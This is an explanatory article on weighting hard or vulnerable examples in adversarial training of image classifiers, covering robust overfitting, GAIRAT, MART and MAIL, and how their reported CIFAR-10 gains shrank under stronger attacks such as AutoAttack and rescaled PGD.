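# Weighting hard and vulnerable examples in adversarial training: robustness gains and overfitting

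## What is adversarial training, and what does weighting its examples change?

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. A model that classifies ordinary photographs almost perfectly will often fail on adversarial examples, which are the same photographs with their pixel values shifted by an attacker in amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training replaces the original training images with adversarial examples, paired with the correct labels. Some images are much easier to attack than others. The model mislabels some after a slight change but classifies others correctly whatever the attacker tries. This raises the question of whether easily attacked images should count more or less than the rest during training.

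Some methods give hard or vulnerable examples more weight, and others give them less. The argument for more weight is that images near the border between two classes determine where that border lies. The argument for less is that the model can fit some of these images only in ways that don't help on new data, and that it becomes less robust as it does so. Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and most of that from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

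### The attack, the objective and the weights

The perturbation budget, written epsilon, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Without it, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. On CIFAR-10, the budget is usually 8/255, which means each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Within this budget, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

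The standard tool for this search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by one fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Pull back any value that has moved further than epsilon from the original.
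5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained their CIFAR-10 models against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven such steps could carry a pixel value 14 away from where it began, so the fourth step does real work. They also gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone now uses, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a training set of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$, it reads:

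$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the worst allowed change $\delta_i$ to each image. The outer part is ordinary training on the changed images. In practice, PGD attacks the current model on each small batch of images, and one training step then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. A classical theorem guarantees that this step moves in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth enough. Neither condition strictly holds for neural networks, so the procedure is justified mainly by its results in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall consistently during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image,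 the final losses were very close together.

Every image counts equally in this objective. Reweighting changes that by multiplying each image's loss by its own weight $\omega_i$. With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the attacked version of image $i$, the objective in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), a method that favours images close to the decision boundary, is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \omega_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i=1$$

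Because the weights average to one, raising the weight of some images means lowering the weight of others. In a batch of four, giving one image a weight of 2.5 leaves the other three with an average weight of 0.5. If all the weights equal one, the formula reduces to plain adversarial training. The weights don't affect the attack, since multiplying an image's loss by a positive number doesn't alter which change to that image increases the loss most. They affect only the outer step, where they set how much each attacked image influences the parameter update.

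### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training can lower robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, accuracy on new data normally keeps improving or holds steady as training continues. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255 and tested it with ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy fell from 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images was still going down.

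They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tested. With the same budget, robust error on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, rose from 39.0% at its best point in training to 45.6% at the end. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, it rose from 71.9% to 78.6%, and on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, from 62.7% to 85.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the error curves smoother but didn't prevent the overfitting. Larger networks reached better robust accuracy, but the gap between their best and final results remained.

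The discovery cast doubt on earlier claims of progress. TRADES, a well-known variant that trades standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) against robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which people took for a clear advance over plain adversarial training. With the same architecture and the same twenty-step PGD attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from the plain method by stopping training at the right time. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%.

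This is why careful papers report results for both the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) and the last. A weighting scheme might raise peak robustness or only slow the decline after it, and readers can't tell which from a single result. If researchers choose the best checkpoint by its score on the test set, information from the test leaks into the choice. The leak seems to be small here. When Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a smaller network, its robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint by test score.

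### Why a robust accuracy needs a named attack

An attack can fail to find a harmful change to an image even when one exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, and a better search lowers it. The main CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

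Running PGD for more steps does not always make it a strong enough attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD. Its fixed step size suits some models and not others, and it uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches full confidence. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but greatly increases the model's confidence, so PGD may have no usable gradient. This is called gradient masking. The model resists the attack because its gradients are uninformative, and a different attack may easily succeed.

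AutoAttack is a test suite that combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

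AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models with no random component, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One defence had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% against the version with the other loss. Plain adversarial training lost far less accuracy. The early-stopped CIFAR-10 model from Rice and colleagues fell from a reported 58% to 53.42%. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It has since become the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models.

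### The weighting already inside the loss

Plain adversarial training gives every image a weight of one, but it doesn't follow that every image has the same influence. Cross-entropy equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The model gets its probabilities by exponentiating its raw class scores $z$ and dividing by their total, and with that rule the derivative of the loss with respect to the true-class score $z_y$ is

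$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p - 1$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the true-class score therefore has magnitude $1-p$. If the model gives one image $p = 0.2$ and another $p = 0.9$, the magnitudes are 0.8 and 0.1, so the gradient is eight times as large for the first image. In adversarial training, $p$ is the probability after the attack, so images that the attacker can easily get misclassified already dominate the updates, even without added weights.

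Explicit weights multiply this factor. If the hard image has a weight of 2 and the easy one has a weight of 0.5, the ratio of their influence grows from 8 to 32. Swapping the weights reduces the ratio to 2, so a scheme that "downweights" hard images may well leave them with more influence than the easy ones. The easy image would need eight times the weight of the hard one to have equal influence.

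An image's effect on the model's parameters also depends on how strongly each score responds to each parameter, which varies from image to image. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) found in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* that the errors in the predicted probabilities are nevertheless a good proxy for the full gradient after the first few epochs of ordinary training.

### What "hard" can mean

A weighting scheme needs a measure of how hard each image is, and the published measures disagree. The geometry-aware method counts the PGD steps needed to make the current model misclassify the image. Images that need few steps are close to the decision boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that this count takes only a few values and depends on the path the attack takes. In their example, ordinary PGD stalled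 and had still not fooled the model after 50 steps, so the image looked very safe, but a PGD variant with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the model at step 15.

Their replacement is the probability margin, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. If the model gives the true class 0.6 and another class 0.4, the margin is 0.2. If both get 0.5, the margin is zero and the image lies on the boundary. If the true class gets 0.4 and the other 0.6, the margin is −0.2 and the model is wrong. The margin is continuous, needs no step count, and can be computed on either the original or the attacked image.

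Both of these describe the model at one moment, but other measures follow an image through training. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), who blame robust overfitting on the hardest images, average each image's adversarial loss over all epochs in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They then rank the images by that average, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, select hard images by accumulated 0-1 loss, which counts how often the model got each image wrong during training. Such records are useful late in training, because once a model has memorized a wrongly labelled image, the image's current margin may be large even though its record still shows many errors.

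The error-vector norm is the length of the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (one for the true class, zero for the others). With two classes it is about 1.13 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.14 at $p = 0.9$, the same eightfold ratio as before. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) describes it among the methods for choosing training data. Paul and colleagues computed it a few epochs into ordinary training and averaged it over ten runs. On CIFAR-10 they could discard the lower-scoring half of the training set without losing accuracy on unaltered images. But leaving out a small group with the highest scores improved accuracy, and the benefit grew when they corrupted some of the labels. The high-scoring images evidently include both useful and harmful ones.

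That mixture is easier to understand once one separates four things that "hard" can mean. An image may be:

- near the boundary, so that a small change tips it into another class;
- atypical, such as a car from an angle that hardly any other training image shows;
- ambiguous, so that people too might disagree about the label;
- mislabelled, so that the model is "wrong" only because the label is.

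Images near the boundary and images with wrong labels can overlap, but they call for different treatment. Giving more weight to a clear image near the boundary may sharpen the boundary, while giving more weight to a clear photograph of a truck labeled "ship" teaches the model an error. The usual measures are poor at separating the two kinds. Liu and colleagues examined the images they ranked hardest and found a mix, some ambiguous and some with incorrect labels. The step count is zero for any image that the model already misclassifies, whether it lies just past the boundary or far beyond it. The margin does distinguish those two cases, but Wang and colleagues give the largest weights to the most negative margins, where one would expect wrong labels. The meaning of "hard" can shift even within one paper. Lee and colleagues select hard images by accumulated errors, describe them as outliers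 or images with corrupted labels, and define them in their first theoretical model by distance from the boundary.

Example hardness is also different from attack strength. Hardness depends on an image and its label, whereas an attack grows stronger with a larger budget or a better search, so either can be varied while the other is held fixed. Lee and colleagues took the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images and trained models with budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8. The average error-vector norm stayed small for the easy images at every budget but rose markedly for the hard images as the budget grew. Training methods can also act on either hardness or strength. Reweighting keeps the full-strength attack and changes how much its result counts, whereas friendly adversarial training, a related method, stops PGD at or soon after the first error and so trains on a milder version of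 the image.

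## Why would more weight on vulnerable examples help?

If a network can fit only some of its adversarial training data, it should fit the images that matter most for robustness. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues use this idea to argue for giving vulnerable images more weight. Their scheme, GAIRAT, shifts weight from guarded images, which the model still classifies correctly under attack, to attackable images, which an attacker can easily get misclassified. The argument has four premises: even large networks have trouble fitting adversarial data, images near the decision boundary determine its position, guarded images come to dominate training because there are so many of them, and the loss alone doesn't correct for this.

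### Limited capacity

ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and the larger ResNet-50 can fit every ordinary training image in CIFAR-10. Attacked images are much harder to fit. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on them for 100 epochs, the training error rarely reached zero. Adding many more parameters reduced the error only by a small constant factor. A larger perturbation budget made the images even harder to fit, and at 16/255 ResNet-18 had difficulty fitting even the unaltered training images.

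Zhang and colleagues explain that ordinary training only has to classify single points correctly, whereas adversarial training has to classify a whole neighbourhood around each point correctly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With a budget of 8, each can take up to 17 whole-number values, so there are as many as $17^{3072}$ versions of one image that should all get the same label. Giving them all the same label takes up model capacity, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that training should use that capacity on the images that matter.

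The premise that models have insufficient capacity holds only with qualifications. "Insufficient" here means insufficient within 100 epochs. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) cites work by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) in which a model reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set but did far worse on test images, so its problem was generalisation rather than capacity. In GAIRAT's own experiments, a small eight-layer network also suffered less from robust overfitting than ResNet-18 did. If a shortage of capacity caused the overfitting, one would expect the opposite.

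More recent evidence supports the broader idea that adversarial training competes for capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that as adversarial training got stronger, the number of features tended to grow in networks with plenty of capacity for their task and to shrink when the task was demanding relative to the network. The result doesn't establish which images should get the capacity, though.

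### Images near the boundary

The second premise comes from the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that places its boundary using only the training points closest to it, called support vectors. In the simplest version, deleting all the other points would not move the boundary. Zhang and colleagues think attackable images have a similar role in adversarial training. They plotted a robust ResNet-18's class scores for 1,000 images per class in two dimensions, and the images that became misclassified after few PGD steps generally lay close to the boundary between classes.

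Unlike a support vector machine, a neural network may still need the training images far from the decision boundary. *Robust Alignment* (2026) varied the strength of the training attack separately for "boundary samples", which the model barely classifies correctly, and for the remaining images. Changing the attack on the boundary samples had little effect on the final robustness, but weakening it on the others greatly reduced robustness.

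This is a reason to worry about GAIRAT, which gives weights near zero to the images that *Robust Alignment* found it vital to attack fully. An image with such a weight contributes almost nothing to training, however strong the attack on it. The evidence is indirect, though, because GAIRAT doesn't weaken the attack on any image.

### The growing crowd of guarded images

Guarded images may dominate the update if there are enough of them, even if each has little influence. Suppose that after the attack a model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on 90 guarded images and 0.2 on 10 vulnerable ones. The gradient factor $1-p$ is 0.1 for each guarded image and 0.8 for each vulnerable one. The totals are 9 and 8, so the guarded images have slightly more combined influence.

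To track the number of guarded images, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and recorded at every epoch how many PGD steps each of the 50,000 training images withstood. The number of guarded images jumped when the learning rate first fell, at epoch 30, and kept rising afterwards. Robust overfitting set in over the same period. They concluded that the model was training mostly on images it already handled well and learning too little from the few it still got wrong.

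The timing fits this account, but it would also fit others, because cutting the learning rate changes many things at once. Friendly adversarial training provides somewhat better evidence. When it stopped the attack early enough, the share of guarded images rose slowly, the model did not overfit, and adding GAIRAT's weights neither helped nor hurt. These results would be expected if the large share of guarded images were the problem. But this variant also gains robustness more slowly, which alone could explain the lack of overfitting, and Liu and colleagues attribute overfitting to the hardest images instead.

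### The blocking effect

Cross-entropy already gives more influence to images with a high loss. In ordinary training this often works well, because images near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it have large losses, and images far from it on the right side have almost none. Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training weakens this link between loss and closeness to the boundary. The attacker chooses the version of each image with the highest loss, and the model is trained to lower the loss on exactly those versions. As training succeeds, loss becomes a less reliable measure of which images are still vulnerable, which is a reason to add explicit weights.

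They call this the blocking effect, and it is their reason for measuring vulnerability by how many attack steps an image withstands rather than by its loss. Their evidence for the effect is mostly indirect. Weights based on the step count raised robust accuracy under PGD, but that could have happened even if the loss was still informative.

### How GAIRAT sets the weights

GAIRAT needs almost no extra computation, since it gets the step count from the attack that training runs anyway. For each batch, it works as follows:

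1. Before each of the $K$ PGD steps, check whether the model still classifies the current version of the image correctly. If it does, add one to a counter $\kappa$.
2. Take the PGD step in either case, so that the attack always runs to the end.
3. Convert $\kappa$ into a weight.
4. Divide each weight by the total for the batch.
5. Update the model on the weighted losses.

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has $\kappa = 0$, and one that stays correct at every check has $\kappa = K$. The weight is

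$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting that moves the curve. With $\lambda = 0$ and $K = 10$, the weight is almost exactly 1 at $\kappa = 0$, then 0.5 at $\kappa = 5$, and about 0.00005 at $\kappa = 10$. Most of the fall takes place between $\kappa = 3$ and $\kappa = 7$, so the function behaves rather like a switch. Consider a batch of eight images, four of which withstand the whole attack:

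| PGD steps withstood | Weight before normalising | Weight after normalising to an average of 1 | Share of the batch's total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 3.20 | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.982 | 3.14 | 39.3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 20.0% |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| 10 (four images) | 0.00005 each | 0.0001 each | 0.002% each |

Three of the eight images hold 99.3% of the weight. The weight can be far more concentrated late in training, when most images are guarded. In a batch of 128 with one image at $\kappa = 0$ and the rest at $\kappa = 10$, that one image would hold 99.4% of the weight. If it had the wrong label, nearly the whole update would train the model towards that label. Zhang and colleagues mention that one could discard misclassified images far from the boundary as outliers, but they chose not to consider outliers and gave all misclassified images large weights.

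GAIRAT's counter also misses some vulnerable images. The last check comes before the last PGD step, so an image that is misclassified only after step 10 gets the same maximum count, and the same tiny weight, as one that is never misclassified. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a small proportion of the CIFAR-10 images with the maximum count were vulnerable.

GAIRAT starts with a burn-in period in which every weight equals one, because distance from the boundary means little while the model is still poor. In the main experiments, this period lasted for the first 60 of 120 epochs, until the first cut in the learning rate. Shorter burn-in periods gave more robustness under PGD but slightly lower standard accuracy, while longer ones gave a slight gain in robustness with no loss of accuracy.

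The formula is a heuristic, and Zhang and colleagues leave the best choice of weights as an open question. They compared the tanh formula with a straight line, $1-\kappa/(K+1)$, and with a sigmoid of the same expression, $\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)$. The tanh version did best under twenty-step PGD. Since $(1+\tanh u)/2$ is a sigmoid of $2u$, the tanh version is a steeper form of the sigmoid version. The straight line gives the most attackable images 11 times the weight of the most guarded ones, whereas the tanh formula gives them about 22,000 times as much. Lowering $\lambda$, which makes the weight drop at smaller step counts, raised robust accuracy further but reduced standard accuracy.

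### GAIRAT's results on CIFAR-10

The main test used WRN-32-10, a wide network with much more capacity than ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues trained it five times with each method and reported the medians. They attacked the trained networks with PGD-20, which runs for twenty steps, and PGD+, which runs for forty steps from each of five random starting points.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain adversarial training | GAIRAT |
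|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, best checkpoint | 86.92 | 85.75 |
| PGD-20, best checkpoint | 51.96 | 57.81 |
| PGD-20, last checkpoint | 46.73 | 53.76 |
| PGD+, best checkpoint | 51.28 | 55.61 |
| PGD+, last checkpoint | 46.08 | 50.32 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.85 percentage points of accuracy under PGD-20 and lost 1.17 on unaltered images. This was unusual, because most methods at the time either gained robustness but lost more accuracy on unaltered images, or improved that accuracy without adding robustness. Combining the weights with friendly adversarial training beat plain adversarial training on both measures, with 88.59% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.21% under PGD-20.

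The table gives less support to the claim that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting. Under PGD-20, plain adversarial training lost 5.23 points between its best and last checkpoints and GAIRAT lost 4.05, a modest improvement. Under PGD+, the losses were 5.20 and 5.29, so GAIRAT brought no improvement. GAIRAT mostly reached a higher peak and then declined about as much. Its peak also came later, at epoch 90 or 92 instead of 60 or 61. In a separate ResNet-18 experiment, GAIRAT had higher error than plain adversarial training on attacked training images and lower error on attacked test images, so it did narrow the gap between training and test error in that experiment.

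Robust accuracy also fell more for GAIRAT than for plain adversarial training when the attack changed from PGD-20 to the stronger PGD+, by 2.20 points against 0.68 at the best checkpoint. The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues added the weights to TRADES on a slightly deeper network. The weights raised robust accuracy from 56.43% to 63.32% under PGD-20, but only from 54.33% to 56.77% under PGD+. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT doesn't do equally well against all attacks. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) found that GAIRAT and similar methods tend to be less robust than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

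### MART: weighting consistency by doubt

An earlier method applies its weights differently. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) noted that adversarial training attacks every image, even those that the model already gets wrong without an attack. To test whether these images matter, they adversarially trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10. They then selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without an attack, and an equal number that it classified correctly, and retrained the network several times while treating one group or the other differently.

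Leaving the misclassified images unattacked drastically reduced robustness, while leaving the correctly classified images unattacked made only a slight difference. Replacing ten-step PGD with a weak one-step attack hardly mattered for the misclassified images but lowered robustness when applied to the correctly classified ones. (*Robust Alignment* reports much the same about boundary samples.) The largest improvement came from adding a loss term on the misclassified images that rewards the model for giving the same prediction before and after the attack. The same term helped less on the correctly classified images.

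These results favour acting on the outer, training step and not on the attack, which is also what GAIRAT does. Wang, Zou and colleagues turned them into misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART. For an image $x$, its attacked version $\tilde{x}$ and its label $y$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(\tilde{x})\;-\;\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\tilde{x})\Big)\;+\;c\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)\cdot\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

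Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for class $k$. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the second penalises a high probability for the most likely wrong class. The third, the consistency term, uses the KL divergence to measure how much the attack changes the model's prediction. It is multiplied by a constant $c$, set to 5 in the main comparisons, and by the weight $1-p_y(x)$, which is larger when the model gives the true class a lower probability on the unaltered image. The weight is 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 0.8 if it is 0.2.

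MART's weighting is milder than GAIRAT's in two ways. First, its weights don't have to average to one, so giving one image more weight doesn't reduce another's, and every image keeps its full cross-entropy loss. Second, the weighted term penalises inconsistent predictions rather than disagreement with the label. If a photograph of a truck is labelled "ship", extra weight on that term mainly pushes the model to give the same answer with and without an attack. The first two terms still train the model towards the wrong label, but MART doesn't increase their weight.

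With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang, Zou and colleagues reported that MART reached 55.57% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.55% for plain adversarial training and 50.25% for TRADES. On unaltered images, MART's accuracy was 83.07%, compared with 84.44% for plain adversarial training. On a wide network, MART's accuracy under attack fell from 58.56% at its best checkpoint to 57.39% at the end of training, while plain adversarial training fell further, from 52.68% to 49.31%.

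The weighting accounts for only part of this. Removing the doubt factor lowered robustness throughout training, but replacing the first two terms with plain cross-entropy also lowered it substantially, and the researchers credited the consistency term with limiting overfitting after epoch 80. Zhang and colleagues later replaced the doubt factor with GAIRAT's weight and saw little change, so the exact measure of vulnerability may not matter much there.

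### MAIL: a continuous margin

Wang, Liu and colleagues accepted GAIRAT's reasoning but not its step count, which they replaced with the probability margin. Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), computes the weight as

$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big)$$

where PM is the margin, $\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight falls and $\beta$ sets the margin at which it equals 0.5. Normalising and a burn-in period follow as in GAIRAT. They mostly computed the margin on the attacked image, which worked slightly better than using the original. The margin then still depends on how well PGD did its job, although it no longer depends on how many steps PGD took.

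How MAIL distributes weight depends heavily on its settings. MAIL-AT, which weights the cross-entropy loss, uses a slope of 10 and a $\beta$ of −0.5. By the published formula, an image that the attack pushes exactly onto the boundary gets a weight of 0.007, and one with a margin of −0.8 gets 0.95. MAIL-AT therefore emphasises images pushed far past the boundary more than those that end up on it. MAIL-TRADES weights only the consistency term in TRADES, with a slope of 2 and a $\beta$ of 0. The same two images get weights of 0.50 and 0.83, and no image can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another.

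The gentler version held up better. These are the averages of five ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10:

| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.86 | 48.91 | 44.90 |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 44.22 |
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 48.10 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 50.60 |

MAIL-AT's gain of more than six points under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES gained 2.5 points under AutoAttack but lost about two points of accuracy on unaltered images. On WRN-32-10, its advantage over TRADES under AutoAttack shrank to half a point (53.90% against 53.40%), which is close to the variation between runs.

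A fine-grained margin may not be necessary either. When Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in MAIL-TRADES with a step function that had only two weights, 0.2 and 0.8, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.60% to 50.30%. With a third function, which gave some images zero weight, accuracy was only 43.40%. They also warned that MAIL might be more vulnerable to wrong labels than plain adversarial training, because it can give mislabelled images too much weight and make the model fit noise.

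### How these methods differ from boosting and focal loss

Giving hard examples more weight is a much older idea than adversarial training. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains a series of classifiers, each with more weight on the examples that the previous one got wrong, and combines their votes. Its weights accumulate over the rounds, whereas GAIRAT, MART and MAIL train a single network and recompute the weights from its current state at every update. An image therefore loses its extra weight as soon as it is no longer hard for the model.

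Focal loss is more closely related and multiplies cross-entropy by a power of $1-p$, usually the square, which gives a factor of 0.64 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.9$. Zhang and colleagues say GAIRAT differs because it measures how hard an image is to attack, whereas earlier methods rely on the loss, which the blocking effect makes less informative. MART's doubt factor is also a function of $p$, but it uses the probability before the attack and multiplies the consistency term.

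MAIL fits the distinction less well. With two classes, the probability margin is $2p-1$, so MAIL-AT's weight depends only on the loss on the attacked image, as the factor in focal loss would. With ten classes the connection is looser but still close. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons by Wang, Liu and colleagues, MAIL-AT did better than GAIRAT under every attack. It should have done worse if the blocking effect made the loss a poor guide to vulnerability, so a measure of vulnerability separate from the loss seems to matter less than Zhang and colleagues supposed.

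## Did the reported gains survive stronger attacks?

The reported gains mostly did not survive stronger attacks. In 2021 and 2022, three groups attacked GAIRAT models with methods other than standard PGD, and all three found the models less robust than ones trained without example weighting. The new attacks had the same perturbation budget as the earlier ones but were better at finding adversarial examples within it.

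### Rescaling the scores

Croce and Hein showed that PGD can fail on a very confident model because cross-entropy then has almost no gradient. When a model's raw class scores lie close together, a different problem arises, which an attacker can reduce by multiplying every score by the same positive number $\alpha$ before computing the gradient.

Suppose a model gives an image's true class a score of 1.0, the closest rival 0.9 and the other eight classes 0. An attacker should aim for the rival, which is only 0.1 behind. But an attack that maximizes cross-entropy pushes up each wrong class's score in proportion to its probability. The rival's probability is 0.19 and the other eight classes total 0.61, so the rival gets only 24% of the push. If the attacker multiplies the scores by 10 before computing cross-entropy, the rival gets 99.9%.

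On a model with wider gaps between logits, the same scaling shrinks the gradient instead. If the true class's logit exceeds that of its only close competitor by 2, multiplying the logits by 10 widens the gap to 20, and the gradient factor $1-p$ falls to about two billionths.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone, using its published code. They attacked it with rescaled PGD, trying scaling factors $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100. The rescaling applies only while the attacker constructs the image, which the model then classifies as usual. GAIRAT did worst at $\alpha = 10$, while plain and friendly adversarial training did worst at $\alpha = 1$, which is ordinary PGD.

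| Robust accuracy (%) | PGD-20, originally reported | PGD-20, scores × 10 | PGD+, originally reported | PGD+, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 drops from 53.76% to 43.89%, which is below the 46.73% reported for plain adversarial training. This comparison is rough because the 53.76% is the median of GAIRAT's original runs at the last checkpoint, whereas the 43.89% comes from the retrained model. The baseline appears to rise from 46.73% to 52.61%, but the higher figure comes from a different, publicly available model, so the increase isn't purely an effect of rescaling. The most sensible comparison uses the lowest figure for each method. It puts GAIRAT about three points behind, a small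 gap between separately trained models, whereas the reported results put it seven points ahead.

Running PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* includes tests with 10 to 100 steps, in which accuracy levelled off, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very small steps barely lowered it. PGD had converged on input changes that were far from the most damaging ones available.

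### The reply from GAIRAT's authors

Zhang and colleagues had seen signs of this themselves. In an appendix, they report that robust accuracy fell to around 40% under the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which raises the highest wrong-class score relative to the true-class score instead of raising cross-entropy. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. In their conclusion, they argue that nobody can expect a defence trained against one attack to withstand all existing attacks, and they cite earlier advice to train on examples from every known attack.

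The later attacks were a fair test because they stayed within the same budget as the attack used in training. They would not have been if they had made larger changes, or changes of another kind, such as rotating the image. The training objective covers every change of at most 8/255 per pixel value, including any harmful ones that C&W finds and PGD misses. Hitaj and colleagues' attack is even closer to the one used in training, since it is PGD with one number altered.

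The mismatch also doesn't explain why GAIRAT's accuracy drops so much more than that of plain adversarial training, which normally trains against PGD alone too. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation more directly in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. They trained GAIRAT on C&W examples, so that the training and test attacks matched, and saw the same kind of drop under C&W as before.

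One version of GAIRAT did well under AutoAttack, reaching 59.64%. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 500,000 additional images and included C&W examples. The method they built on reached 59.53% with the same additional images and no weights, so the weights can't account for much of the result. This version also used the weights differently, to divide each image's consistency loss between its PGD and C&W versions, so a guarded image kept its full influence.

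### Results attack by attack

Kanai and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 using a variant of ResNet-18, training each model three times and testing the best checkpoints. Besides GAIRAT, MAIL and MART, they included MMA (max-margin adversarial training), which gives each image its own perturbation budget instead of its own weight. In the table, PGD and C&W run for 100 steps. SPSA estimates gradients by sampling the model's outputs at nearby images, so it can still work when the model's gradients are uninformative.

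| Accuracy (%) | Unaltered images | PGD | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| MART | 78.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| MMA | 85.5 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
| GAIRAT | 78.7 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| MAIL | 79.5 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |

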